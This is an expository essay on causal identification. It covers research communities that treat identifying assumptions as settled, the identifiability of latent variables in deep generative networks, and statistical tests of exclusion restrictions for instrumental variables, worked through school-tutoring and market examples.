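These results are a problem for the proposal to trust the parts of a model that more data leave unchanged, because an assumption can also stay unchanged. In the analysis with a flat prior for β, beliefs about γ are exactly the same after data on a million pupils as before any data. The analyst supplied those beliefs, and the data don't bear on them. Yet they meet the proposal's criterion better than any estimate could, since an estimate moves at least a little as the sample grows.

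A learned network can contain a crude equivalent. If one of its inputs is zero in every training example, the weights attached to that input have no effect on the network's training error, so ordinary training doesn't adjust them. Unless the training method shrinks all weights by default, they keep their random starting values, and more examples of the same kind won't change them.

An investigator can partly guard against this by rerunning the analysis with a different prior or, for a network, different starting values. With enough pupils, any reasonable prior leads to a sum of 1.2, but the split between β and γ changes with the prior. The investigator can also check how fast the uncertainty shrinks. Between 10,000 and a million pupils, the standard deviation for the sum falls by a factor of ten, while the one for β stays close to 0.1.

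Neither check can validate the assumptions that identify a quantity. If an analyst fixes γ at zero, the estimate of β will no longer depend on the prior and its uncertainty will shrink at the normal rate, but the estimate will still converge to 1.2. A model that allows for uncertainty about γ would look worse by comparison, because its uncertainty about β would stop shrinking.

### A research community that forgets its doubts

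A strict Bayesian would have to carry the doubt about γ into every later study. Ellis and Spiegler (2025), in *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics*, model a simpler practice, in which a research community debates whether an identifying assumption is plausible before accepting a study and afterwards treats the assumption as a fact. They think economists behave somewhat like this, since referees and seminar audiences argue about a study's identification strategy but later papers that cite the study rarely reopen the argument. In an earlier version, Ellis and Spiegler (2024) suggest that the motive is to reach consensus, which science is supposed to produce, because without identification people with different priors could disagree forever.

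In the model, one opportunity for a study arises in each period. Some unknowns, such as the effect of interest, are the same in every study, while a number θ, which measures how far the design falls short of the ideal, varies from study to study. The community can see θ, but it can interpret the results only by assuming that θ is 0. It compares the distribution of data it would expect given the actual θ with the distribution it would expect if θ were 0. If the two differ by more than a fixed tolerance, it ignores the study. Otherwise it accepts the study and updates its beliefs as though θ were 0. The measure of difference in the examples is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same data.

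One of their examples is an experiment on altruism with the result

s = ω₁ + θω₂ + ε.

Here ω₁ is how generous people really are, ω₂ is the extra generosity they show because they want an observer to think well of them, and ε is standard normal noise. Since the community always updates as though θ were 0, it learns nothing about ω₂.

For example, suppose ω₁ is 1, ω₂ is 0.8, and θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The community starts with a standard deviation of 1 for each unknown and expects ω₂ to be 0. With a tolerance of about 0.0134, it accepts studies with θ up to 0.71 at first. After ten accepted studies the limit has fallen to 0.52, because the community is surer of ω₁ and the same contamination is more noticeable. But the limit never falls below 0.5. In the long run the average θ among accepted studies is 0.25, so the community becomes certain that ω₁ is 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.2.

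Standards do not tighten in another case Ellis and Spiegler consider, where an instrument may be related to the confounder. Whether the community accepts a study then depends only on the community's beliefs about a parameter that the identifying assumption removes from the analysis. Accepted studies never change those beliefs, so the community remains as willing to rely on the instrument as it was at the start, however many studies are done.

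Their main result on long-run beliefs covers a broad class of models in which the assumption omits at least one relevant unknown and a larger θ makes the data less like the ideal. Under a further technical condition, any belief the community can settle on puts all its probability on a single answer. In most of these models, that answer is wrong for almost every true state of the world. ("Most" here means that almost any small change to a model in the class produces one with this property.) The community would be right only if the errors in the accepted studies cancelled exactly. In a variant with yes-or-no results, there is more than one answer the community could settle on, so chance results early on may affect what it ends up believing.

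Ellis and Spiegler also study a case much like the voucher's, in which each observation is the sum of two unknowns plus noise. The researcher fixes the unknown with the smaller uncertainty at its current best guess, attributes the whole gap between the observed and expected values to the other, and then repeats the process. Suppose the researcher starts with guesses of 1 for β and 0 for γ, with a standard deviation of 1 for each and for the noise, and the true sum is 1.2. Averaged over many possible samples, the final estimates are 1.13 for β and 0.07 for γ if the researcher updates β first, and 1.07 and 0.13 if γ is first. Either way, the researcher learns the correct sum but becomes certain of a division that is almost surely wrong. A Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would also learn the sum, but would keep a standard deviation of 0.71 for each part.

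Ellis and Spiegler concede that it is extreme to suppose a community never reconsiders an assumption. They also point out that the community could do better by combining studies with different known values of θ. In the altruism example, studies with θ = 0.1 would average 1.08 and studies with θ = 0.4 would average 1.32. Together, those averages imply that ω₂ is 0.8 and ω₁ is 1. The model rules this out because researchers can't repeat past opportunities and usually judge identification one study at a time. That seems a fair picture of refereeing, but less so of fields that routinely pool their studies. Pooling would still require researchers to measure θ correctly and to assume that ω₂ is the same in every study.

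## Proofs about latent variables in deep networks

An econometrician can exclude rainfall from a demand equation because rainfall is a measured variable and the equation is known to describe buyers. A trained deep network has no labelled variables or equations to which such an exclusion could apply. It passes its input through layers of arithmetic, and each layer produces many intermediate numbers that nobody named in advance. Some of these numbers may track real causes, such as the lighting in a photograph or the activity of a group of genes.

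Theorists usually assume that latent variables z produce the observations x through an unknown function f, so that x = f(z). The network learns its own versions of f and z. Theorists then ask whether a network that reproduces the distribution of x exactly must also have latents that match the real ones.

### A line between two mismeasured variables

Koopmans and Reiersol began their 1950 paper with a small problem of this kind, which fits easily into a school. Let η be a pupil's true skill at arithmetic and βη the same pupil's true skill at algebra. The school sees only two test scores, each with an error:

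y₁ = η + u₁

y₂ = βη + u₂

All quantities are deviations from their averages. The errors are normal and independent of η, though they may be correlated with each other. Suppose the true slope β is 2, η and both errors have variance 1, and the errors happen to be uncorrelated.

If η is normal too, the variances of the scores (2 and 5) and their covariance (2) describe them completely. A slope of −1 fits these numbers equally well if η has variance 0.1 and the errors have variances 1.9 and 4.9 and covariance 2.1. Any slope will fit if the variance of η is small enough.

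Now suppose that true skill is skewed, with a few pupils far ahead of the rest, so that the average of η³ is 2. Normal errors add nothing to third-order averages, so the averages of y₁³, y₁²y₂ and y₁y₂² are 2, 4 and 8. Each is β times the one before, so their ratios give the slope of 2. If skill is normally distributed, all three averages are zero and the ratios are undefined.

The school can test whether its scores are skewed, but it has to assume that the errors, which are latent, are normal. Suppose a few pupils saw both tests in advance, which adds a skewed error to both scores and raises each of the three averages by 2, to 4, 6 and 10. The ratios are then 1.5 and 1.67. Neither is the true slope, but the school could tell from the mismatch that at least one assumption is false.

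### Rotating the latents

Let a network generate pictures of a disc, with diameter x₁ and brightness x₂, and suppose the truth is

x₁ = 2z₁

x₂ = z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal latents. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2, which are also independent and standard normal. In terms of these,

x₁ = 1.41w₁ − 1.41w₂

x₂ = 0.71w₁ + 0.71w₂

Under either description, diameter has variance 4, brightness has variance 1 and their covariance is 0. Since all the variables are normal, the distributions are identical. But interventions have different effects under the two descriptions. Raising z₁ by 1 widens the disc by 2 and doesn't change its brightness, while raising w₁ by 1 widens it by 1.41 and also brightens it by 0.71. No number of pictures can show which pair of latents corresponds to causes in the world, and every other angle of rotation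 fits the pictures too.

The ambiguity also affects any claim that a causal part has stayed the same. Suppose that in a new batch of pictures the effect of z₁ on diameter is 3 instead of 2. In the original description, only the effect of z₁ has changed. In the rotated description, the effects on diameter go from 1.41 and −1.41 to 2.12 and −2.12, so both latents' effects appear to have changed. Koopmans and Reiersol noticed the same difficulty when psychologists give one set of tests to two populations. Unless the structure is identified, the psychologists may be unable to discover that the two populations share part of it.

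As with the two test scores, distributions that aren't normal can help. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews the theory of independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent latents from mixtures of them. If the mixing is linear and the independent latents are not normal, the data determine the latents up to their order and scale. For example, two independent latents spread evenly over a range fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees stands it on one corner, so w₂ must be near zero whenever w₁ is near its maximum. The rotated latents are ruled out because they are no longer independent.

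### Exclusions in unknown places

An analyst could also remove the rotation by assuming that the second latent has no effect on diameter. Only the original description satisfies this assumption, up to the signs of the latents. The assumption resembles an exclusion restriction, but it also defines the first latent as whatever moves the diameter. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, describe the general version, in which the first observed feature depends on one latent, the second on two, and so on. They point out that this is a problem when there is no reason to single out those features. If w₁ and w₂ were the real causes, the assumption would still give a unique but wrong answer.

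Koopmans and Reiersol compared their market equations with the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's analysis of intelligence tests, where the investigator sees test scores but not the underlying abilities, and doesn't know how many abilities there are. Thurstone assumed that each ability has no effect on some minimum number of tests, but he didn't specify which tests, so his assumption is weaker than an econometric exclusion. If there are two abilities and they may be correlated, someone can always redefine them so that any chosen test depends on only one. Assuming that each ability has no effect on one unspecified test therefore rules nothing out. It is much more informative if two or more tests depend on the same ability alone, because redefining the abilities can't usually produce that pattern.

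Modern theorems use much the same idea. Moran and Aragam call observed features "anchor features" if they depend on only one latent. In linear models, two anchors for each latent rule out rotations, and under some additional assumptions the analyst can find the anchors from the covariances. Koopmans and Reiersol noted that Thurstone's restrictions were also testable in principle, unlike a minimum set of exclusions in designated places.

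### Impossibility results

Deep networks can represent curved functions, and when f can be curved, independence places almost no constraint on the latents, even if they aren't normal. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the argument to a construction that Darmois published in 1952. Given the heights and weights of many children, we can replace each child's weight with its percentile among children of the same height. This percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so it is independent of height. Height and this percentile can therefore serve as the two independent latents. So can weight paired with the percentile of height among children of the same weight, or the sum of height and weight paired with a suitable percentile.

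Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised this construction in 1999, and Locatello and colleagues used a variant in 2019 to make the same point about networks meant to separate the factors behind images. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the consequence "absurd", because if independence is the only criterion, any observed variable could count as one of the latents. Many popular image generators also assume normal latents, so they have the rotation problem too. Neither problem makes their pictures worse. Moran and Aragam emphasise that reproducing a distribution doesn't require identifying the latents that produced it, and they think this helps explain why generation has advanced much faster than understanding.

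Naming and recording the variables wouldn't be enough to determine the effects of interventions either. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) arrange causal questions in a three-level hierarchy: what an observer sees, what happens under interventions, and what would have happened to the same individual under a different intervention. They prove that, without further assumptions, the distribution of observations never determines all the effects of interventions.

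The same observations can come from structures with different causal effects. Let A and B be independent fair coins that nobody sees. Set X equal to A. Let Y equal B when X equals A, and let Y equal X otherwise. Without intervention, X always equals A, so Y always equals B, and X and Y look like two unrelated coins. But if someone sets X to 1, X differs from A half the time, and the probability that Y is 1 rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Setting X to 0 lowers that probability to 1/4. The observations would be exactly the same if X and Y were two independent fair coins and X had no effect on Y.

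Experiments also leave some questions open. Suppose half the pupils would pass only with tutoring and the other half only without it. A randomised experiment would find a pass rate of one half in both groups, just as it would if tutoring affected nobody and half would pass regardless. The causal hierarchy theorem shows that experiments determine all such individual-level facts only in a negligible set of cases. Ibeling and Icard add that no assumption strong enough to let experiments determine these facts in general is statistically verifiable, even with every possible experiment. They count a hypothesis as verifiable if some series of tests keeps the rate of false confirmations below a fixed bound and is certain to confirm the hypothesis in the limit if it is true. Their result does not apply to average effects, which experiments can measure.

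In 2021, Xia and colleagues extended the hierarchy theorem to neural causal models, in which a network computes each structural equation. The extension is intuitive because networks that can represent the true equations can usually also represent rival ones, such as the version of the school example with no confounder.

### Settings that shift the latents

Theorems showing that latent variables can be identified require some extra source of information. In one large family of results, the analyst also observes an auxiliary variable, such as the hospital, country or period each observation came from.

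For example, suppose the disc pictures also come from a second workshop, where z₁ has variance 4 and z₂ still has variance 1. The original latents are independent in both workshops. The rotated latents have covariance (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 in the second workshop, so an analyst who assumes independence in both can reject the rotated latents. If both variances had risen to 4, the rotated latents would have stayed independent, and the analyst could not have used the second workshop to reject them.

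Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof for curved functions. In setting s, the logarithm of the density of x is

Σᵢ [bᵢ(zᵢ) + λₛᵢ qᵢ(zᵢ)] + log |det J(x)|

Here J describes how the inverse of f stretches space, and λₛᵢ is the only part that depends on the setting. Subtracting the same expression for a baseline setting removes J and the functions bᵢ, leaving

Σᵢ (λₛᵢ − λ₀ᵢ) qᵢ(zᵢ)

Any other network that fits the data must give the same differences with its own latents. If there are more settings than latents, and the shifts are varied enough, that network's functions of its latents must be linear combinations of the true functions. Linear ICA can then separate them. But when only the variances shift, qᵢ is the square of the latent, so the analyst can't recover the latent's sign. Khemakhem and colleagues proved more general versions of this result in 2020.

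The auxiliary variable resembles an instrument in that it shifts a cause from outside, and the analyst can test whether it shifts the observations at all. The assumption that the latents are independent within each setting is harder to test. If the latents are normal and the mixing is linear, any two covariance matrices are consistent with some pair of latents that is independent in both settings, so data from two settings can't contradict the assumption. A third setting makes a test possible, much as surplus exclusion restrictions do for instruments, because three covariance matrices are generally not consistent with any such pair.

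### Sparse links, several views and interventions

Other theorems restrict which latents affect which features. Moran and colleagues extended anchor features to nonlinear functions in 2022. Kivva and colleagues had proposed a weaker requirement for discrete latents in 2021 and shown that it is nearly necessary. For any two latents, each must affect at least one feature that the other doesn't. The analyst doesn't have to specify which latents leave which features unaffected, so this requires less prior knowledge than exclusion restrictions in econometrics. But the requirement fails if every latent affects every pixel.

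Several views of the same thing can also help recover latents. If two photographs show one object under different lighting, the object's latents are the same in both, while the lighting latents differ. A network that keeps all the information common to the two photographs can recover the object's latents as a block, but not each latent separately. The analyst has to know that the photographs show the same object. If they also share a background, the block will include the background's latents.

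Some laboratories can intervene on latents without observing them, as biologists do when they disable a gene and measure the activity of thousands of others. Moran and Aragam review results by Squires and colleagues (2023), who proved that even with linear mixing, nobody can generally recover the arrows between latents without at least one intervention on each. One intervention per latent is enough if it cuts all the influences on that latent from the others.

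The proof again works by cancelling what stays the same. Let z₁ cause z₂, with z₂ = z₁ + noise and both sources of variation standard normal. Apart from constants, the log density is

−½[z₁² + (z₂ − z₁)²]

An intervention that raises the variance of z₁ to 4 replaces z₁² with z₁²/4 in the log density and leaves the other term unchanged. Subtracting the two log densities leaves a multiple of z₁², so comparing the observations before and after the intervention identifies z₁. If an intervention instead removes the effect of z₁ on z₂, the difference involves both latents. The analyst can therefore tell which latent has no causes among the others.

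Buchholz and colleagues extended this result to nonlinear mixing in 2023, assuming normally distributed latents with linear relations between them. Interventions that change a latent's mechanism without cutting it off from its causes identify less, unless the analyst also assumes that the causal graph has few arrows. The proofs also assume that each intervention acts on a single latent. An experimenter can often check this when the target is a measured variable, but here the target is unobserved, and disabling one gene might alter two biological processes.

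| Assumption | What the data then identify | What the analyst can test |
|---|---|---|
| The latents are independent within each setting and shift differently between settings | Each latent, up to order and some transformation of its scale | Whether the observations shift; independence, if there are surplus settings |
| Each latent has suitable features of its own | Each latent, up to order and scale, under further conditions | Some of the implied patterns among features |
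| Two views share certain latents | The shared latents as a block | Whether the views have information in common, but not whether it is the intended information |
| Each intervention acts on one latent and cuts off its causes | The latents and the arrows between them | Whether the change has the form that a single target implies |

### Identified latents need not be causes

Many of these theorems depend less on causality than their wording suggests. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) shows that 30 published results are special cases of a theorem about invariances, which are properties that certain latents share across groups of data. The analyst must know which groups share a property, and latents without such an invariance are generally not identified.

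Yao and colleagues illustrate this with an operation they call a "nintervention". In a chain where z₁ causes z₂ and z₂ causes z₃, they replace the distribution of z₂ but let z₃ still depend on the old value of z₂. This makes no sense as an intervention, since changing a cause should change its effects, but it provides the kind of distributional invariance that existing methods use to find latents. Recovering the latents is therefore not evidence that the changes in the data were real interventions, or that the arrows between the latents are correct.

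Known invariances can still improve causal estimates. Yao and colleagues trained networks to recognise grooming in videos of ants from experiments in which some ants had been exposed to a chemical. They added a penalty for unequal errors across experiments. In one set-up, a moderate penalty reduced the average bias in the estimated treatment effect from 100% of the true effect, with ordinary training, to 20%. Accuracy fell again when the penalty was too strong.

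Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, prove that invariance of a network's predictions is not enough to identify its latents. They consider a network that predicts an outcome from observations when interventions can set all the latents to any values. The predictor with the smallest worst-case error is unique as a function from observations to outcome, but it can be split in many ways into a step that computes latents and a step that predicts the outcome from them. For example, if the outcome depends on z₁ alone, one network could compute z₁ directly, while another computes z₁ + z₂ and z₂ and then subtracts the second from the first. Both networks give the same correct prediction under every intervention. Requiring the second step to be linear still doesn't identify the latents.

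Even a fully identified latent may have no useful interpretation. Moran and Aragam give the example of principal components, which are well-defined combinations of variables but often correspond to no recognisable concept. Researchers who want a latent to represent "size" usually need labels, and must still decide whether they mean physical size, file size or population size.

### Equal test scores and different behaviour

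Language models raise a further problem, because networks that make the same predictions on all the text they are likely to receive can still differ on other text. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, study networks that predict the next symbol in a sequence. They trained one on strings of a's and b's that follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b.

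A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in training. A network could still follow the first rule by adding "bb". Whether it does so has no effect on its training or test error, however many ordinary strings it is trained on. In 20 training runs, the networks completed such prompts according to the first rule 43.7% of the time on average. Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks with an extra objective that encouraged or discouraged this behaviour. All reached the same minimal test error, but they followed the first rule at widely different rates. The 43.7% must therefore come from the design of the network and the training method, not from the distribution of the strings.

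Real text rarely gives a prompt a probability of exactly zero, so enough data would in principle settle the matter, but the difference in test error can be too small to notice. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up one in a billion cases, and the correct probabilities for the next word are 0.6 for one word and 0.4 for another. A network that swaps these probabilities but is otherwise correct would favor the wrong word on every such prompt. Its average error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, would be only about 8 × 10⁻¹¹. Reizinger and colleagues prove a related result for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In their setting, for any positive tolerance, some model within that distance of the true distribution fails to learn from sufficiently long prompts. Adding many such prompts to the training data could expose the failure, but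 it would change the distribution as well as enlarge the sample.

### Effects without identified weights

A causal effect can be identified even when a network's weights and latents are not. If an analyst replaces parental pressure U with parental leniency V = −U, then Y = X + U + W becomes Y = X − V + W. The latent's weight changes from 1 to −1, but the effect of tutoring, X, on Y is still 1.

Fang and Liang (2026), in *Stochastic Neural Networks for Causal Inference with Missing Confounders*, build a method on this idea. The method alternates between filling in plausible values for an unobserved confounder and updating the network's weights. It estimates the average outcome if everyone received a given treatment. Fang and Liang argue that this average is the same for all networks in their class that fit the data, although the weights and the imputed confounder may differ. They state that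 the result holds within a class of sparse networks, which have few active connections, and that the observed distribution alone would not identify the effect. If the true mechanisms lie outside the class, Fang and Liang bound the error by how badly sparse networks approximate those mechanisms.

The tutoring example shows how much the choice of class matters. Written in the form that Fang and Liang use, the true equations are

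U = X/3 + noise

Y = X + U + noise

with noise variances of 2/3 and 1. (The first equation describes what tutoring reveals about parents and doesn't mean that tutoring affects them.) A rival network with the same noise variances has

U = noise

Y = 4X/3 + U + noise

For any given X, the tutoring equations and the rival both give Y an average of 4X/3 and a variance of 5/3, but the tutoring equations imply an effect of 1 and the rival implies 1.333. The rival also has one fewer connection, so a preference for sparse networks would favour the wrong effect. Fang and Liang's theorem requires conditions under which training recovers the true network up to harmless relabellings, and the tutoring equations don't meet them. Their method can also use proxies, which are measured variables related to the confounder and could supply some of the missing information. Fang and Liang report that Rissanen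 and Marttinen (2021) found similar difficulties with an earlier network-based method for imputing confounders, which fails when its latent variable is misspecified or the data are too complex.

### When error grows with the sample

The identification theorems assume the distribution is known exactly, but a real network is trained on a finite sample with an imperfect procedure. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Jiang, 2026) derives how many observations are needed to reach a given error when an auxiliary variable is available. The error is 1 minus the average correlation between the true latents and the best-matching learned ones. An error of ε requires a number of observations roughly proportional to d/(ε²Δ), where d is the number of latents and Δ measures how much their distributions differ between settings. The error should therefore be inversely proportional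 to the square root of the sample size.

In simulations with ten latents and between 500 and 10,000 observations, the error rose with sample size in the first six training configurations, at rates that imply an increase of 11% to 27% over that range. Jiang then tried nine more configurations, and the best result implied a fall of 0.4%, whereas the theory predicts a fall of 78%.

Jiang blames the training procedure, since the theory assumes that the network finds the best possible fit. Some evidence supports this. When training started near the true solution, the error did fall with more data, but only by 11%, from 0.576 with 500 observations to 0.513 with 10,000. The experiments are also hard to reconcile. In one, 5,000 observations are reported to be enough for an error of 0.10 with ten latents, but in another with the same sample size, number of latents and Δ, the errors are between 0.53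 and 0.65.

The latents may not have been identified. These simulations of sample size used five settings for ten latents, but the proof that Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch needs more settings than latents. Jiang requires only that Δ be greater than zero, which isn't enough in general. In the disc example, Δ is positive if both latents have variance 1 in one workshop and 4 in the other, but the rotated latents fit both workshops perfectly. Their correlation with the true latents is 0.71, so a network that learned them would have an error of 0.29 at any sample size.

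## Statistical tests of exclusion restrictions

The school can record vouchers, unlike the latents of a deep network, so it can at least try to test whether the voucher affects marks only through tutoring. The voucher alone gives only one estimate of tutoring's effect on marks. A second instrument would give another estimate, and the two should agree if both instruments affect marks only through tutoring.

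### Comparing two instruments

Suppose the town also hands out bus passes at random, and pupils use them to get to their tutors. Let Z₁ be the voucher and Z₂ the bus pass, both independent of everything else and with variance 1, and let

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + U + E

Y = X + γ₁Z₁ + γ₂Z₂ + U + W

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the direct effects on marks. The estimate from the voucher alone converges to 1 + γ₁, and the estimate from the bus pass alone converges to 1 + γ₂. If neither instrument has a direct effect, both converge to 1.

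Denis Sargan published a test of this kind in 1958. The analyst first combines the instruments by two-stage least squares, which predicts tutoring from all the instruments and then regresses marks on the prediction. If the resulting slope is b, each pupil has a residual of Y − bX. The analyst regresses these residuals on the instruments and computes

J = nR²

where n is the number of pupils and R² is the share of the residuals' variance that the instruments account for. If all the instruments are valid, J approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of instruments minus the number of causes in the equation. Here that is 1, and the test rejects at the 5% level when J exceeds 3.84. Lars Peter Hansen's version of 1982 also covers nonlinear models and errors whose variance differs between pupils. Both are called overidentification tests, because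 they need more instruments than identification does.

If the voucher has a direct effect of 0.2 and the bus pass has none, b converges to 1.1. The residuals then contain 0.1Z₁ − 0.1Z₂, which makes up 1.1% of their variance, so J rises by about 1.1 for every hundred pupils. If both instruments have a direct effect of 0.2, both estimates converge to 1.2 and the residuals contain neither instrument. The table gives the approximate chance that the test rejects.

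| Pupils | No direct effects (b converges to 1) | Direct effect of 0.2 from the voucher only (1.1) | Direct effects of 0.2 from both (1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 18% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 91% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 100% | 5% |

More data makes it easier to detect a disagreement between the instruments, but it can't reveal an error they share. Similar instruments are more likely to share an error. Two voucher schemes run by different charities would both leave families with money for textbooks, so their agreement would prove little. A voucher and a bus pass are a better pair because their direct effects would match only by coincidence.

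A rejection doesn't show which instrument is invalid. Estimates of 1.2 from the voucher and 1 from the bus pass would arise if tutoring raised marks by 1 and the voucher directly raised them by 0.2, but also if tutoring raised marks by 1.2 and the bus pass directly lowered them by 0.2.

In small samples, passing the test can be very weak evidence for the restrictions. Dent and Geweke (1980), in *On Specification in Simultaneous Equation Models*, applied a similar test to a model of the American meat market with 23 annual observations. The demand equation passed, with a statistic of 2.98, below the threshold of 3.84. Yet two standard estimation methods gave price elasticities that differed by a factor of three, and a further test could not rule out a demand equation in which price was unrelated to quantity.

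Dent and Geweke also tested whether investment was exogenous in Trygve Haavelmo's model of the American economy. If it was, future investment should not help explain current income after accounting for past and present investment. The test was inconclusive on the few annual observations from before the war. With quarterly data for 1951 to 1971, future investment was significant at the 0.1% level, so the larger sample helped refute the assumption. But Dent and Geweke warn that passing the test would not have established that investment was exogenous, since other models can have the same implication.

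### Rival structures that pass the same test

Koopmans proved that a sufficient set of exclusions leaves only one structure. Hendry and Mizon (2012), in *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, point out that a different set may also leave only one structure, and that both structures can pass the overidentification test.

Suppose the town has two voucher schemes and two bus-pass schemes, all independent and equally good at increasing tutoring. A unit of either voucher raises marks by 1.2 in total, and a unit of either bus pass raises them by 1. One analyst excludes the bus passes from the equation for marks and finds that tutoring adds 1, while each voucher directly adds 0.2. Another excludes the vouchers and finds that tutoring adds 1.2, while each bus pass directly lowers marks by 0.2. Both analysts have one more exclusion than they need, and both structures fit perfectly. To choose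 between them, the school would have to consider whether a bus pass could plausibly lower a pupil's marks directly.

According to Hendry and Mizon, a computer search has found several overidentified structures that all pass the test against the same unrestricted system. They consider such searches useful for building models. But a search that stops at the first acceptable structure doesn't show how many others it would have found.

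### Inequalities that a valid instrument must satisfy

Even a single instrument can sometimes fail a test. Suppose that tutoring and the exam result are both yes-or-no. Judea Pearl showed in 1995 that a valid instrument must satisfy certain inequalities, including

P(no tutoring and a pass, without a voucher) + P(no tutoring and a fail, with a voucher) ≤ 1

The first term is the share of pupils who pass without tutoring, and the second is the share who fail without it. If the voucher has no direct effect, no pupil can belong to both groups. A lottery makes pupils with and without vouchers alike on average, so the two shares can't add up to more than 100%. Shares of 70% and 50% would mean that either the voucher affects results directly or the lottery was unfair.

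Toru Kitagawa's 2015 test also assumes that vouchers never discourage anyone from having tutoring. Suppose 10% of pupils without vouchers had tutoring and scored between 60 and 70. These pupils would also have had tutoring with a voucher, and if the voucher has no direct effect, their marks would have been the same. So at least 10% of pupils with vouchers must also have had tutoring and scored between 60 and 70. The same reasoning applies to every other range of marks and, with the groups reversed, to pupils who had no tutoring. If any of these minimums is violated, at least one of the assumptions is false.

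Passing these tests shows only that a valid instrument could have produced the data. Suppose nobody gets tutoring without a voucher, half of those with vouchers do, and tutoring has no effect. Every voucher comes with a free textbook, which raises the exam pass rate from 50% to 60% whether or not the pupil has tutoring. All the inequalities that the tests check hold. The instrumental-variable estimate is 0.1/0.5, so an analyst would conclude that tutoring raises the pass rate by 20 percentage points. With a million pupils, the inequalities would still hold and the analyst would report the same 20 points with a smaller standard error.

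### Quarter of birth and random numbers

In 1991, Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger used American men's quarter of birth to estimate how much schooling raises wages. Children born late in the year start school younger, so laws that let pupils leave at a certain birthday keep them in school longer. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the pattern appears in high school but not in college, as expected if the laws are responsible. Angrist and Krueger also combined quarter of birth with year and state of birth, which gave them up to 180 instruments.

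Bound, Jaeger and Baker (1995), in *Problems with Instrumental Variables Estimation*, re-examined the study, which had a sample of more than 300,000 men. When they replaced the men's real quarters of birth with random ones, the estimates and standard errors looked similar to those from the real data.

This can happen in the school example. Suppose an analyst gives every pupil a hundred random numbers and uses them as instruments. The numbers have no effect on tutoring, but in any finite sample they correlate with it slightly by chance, and together they predict a little of it. The part they predict reflects parental pressure as much as the rest of tutoring does, so the estimate falls near 1.333, the slope from ordinary regression, with a standard error of about 0.745/√100, or 0.075.

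The number of pupils doesn't appear in that formula, so the estimate would be about 1.33, give or take 0.15, with a thousand pupils or a million. The overidentification test would reject only about 5% of the time, since all the random numbers lead to the same wrong value.

Bound and colleagues recommended that researchers report an F statistic for how well the instruments predict the supposed cause. This statistic is close to 1 when the instruments are random numbers. If the instruments have some real effect on the cause, that effect stands out from chance correlations in a large enough sample, and the bias towards the ordinary regression estimate disappears.

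The other problem Bound and colleagues described is that a direct effect causes a larger error when the instrument is weak, and a larger sample does not reduce this error. If a unit of voucher raised tutoring by only 0.05 and marks directly by 0.03, the estimate would converge to 1 + 0.03/0.05, or 1.6, while ordinary regression would converge to about 1.5.

Critics have also argued that quarter of birth is related to mothers' characteristics. MIT OpenCourseWare replies that accounting for these characteristics does not overturn Angrist and Krueger's conclusions. This is somewhat convincing, but it applies only to recorded characteristics.

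### The many effects of rain

Rain, the instrument in Koopmans's market, is attractive because neither buyers nor sellers can influence it. But besides changing the harvest, it may keep shoppers at home, which would affect demand directly.

The World Bank's *Are lightning strikes the new rainfall IV?* cites a review by Jonathan Mellon, who found that researchers had used weather as an instrument for at least 195 variables. Each variable is a route by which rain might affect the outcome of some other study. The list doesn't show how large these effects would be in a particular study, and some may be negligible. Still, researchers who use rain as an instrument have to explain why only one route matters in their study, and they could not have drawn up such a list from their own data.

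Researchers can sometimes test an exclusion restriction in a place where the instrument has little or no effect on the treatment. Many studies of civil conflict use rain as an instrument for income, reasoning that drought makes farmers poor and poverty leads to violence. In a working paper discussed on a Harvard IQSS blog, Heather Sarsons looked at Indian districts downstream of dams, where income depends much less on rain. If rain affected conflict only through income, it should have predicted riots poorly there, but it predicted them as well as it did elsewhere. Dams might also change a district in other ways, but this test is more informative than data from another hundred ordinary districts would have been.

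Rain can also correlate with an outcome it doesn't affect. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) explains that this can happen because neighbouring areas tend to have similar rainfall and may also share trends in the outcome. In simulations, standard tests rejected a true hypothesis of no effect in up to 99% of cases. For a study of rain and voter turnout in Norway, the paper uses rain on days without an election as a check, because that rain can't have kept anyone from voting.

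### Valid instruments that disagree

The overidentification test assumes that tutoring helps every pupil equally. If it doesn't, Heckman and Pinto's point about voucher schemes applies, and each instrument measures the average effect on the people who get tutoring because of it, as long as nobody forgoes tutoring because of it. Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist proved this in 1994 and called the effect the local average treatment effect, or LATE. If vouchers mostly increase tutoring among poor families and bus passes mostly increase it among families who live far from a tutor, the test may reject in a large enough sample even though neither instrument has a direct effect.

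New data can therefore change a correct estimate. Suppose tutoring adds 6 marks for struggling pupils and 2 for everyone else. If equal numbers of each take up tutoring because of a voucher scheme, the estimate is 4. If next year's vouchers are advertised in struggling schools, and three-quarters of the pupils who take up tutoring because of them are struggling, the estimate will be 5. Tutoring works as it did before, but someone who expected causal parts to stay the same would wrongly conclude that the effect was an accident of the sample.

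Barua and Lang (2009), in *School Entry, Educational Attainment and Quarter of Birth*, found that one standard instrument in research on school entry was badly biased, whereas another gave a different estimate from theirs because it measured a different local average treatment effect (LATE). They needed a model of how families choose when a child starts school to distinguish bias from a difference in LATE.

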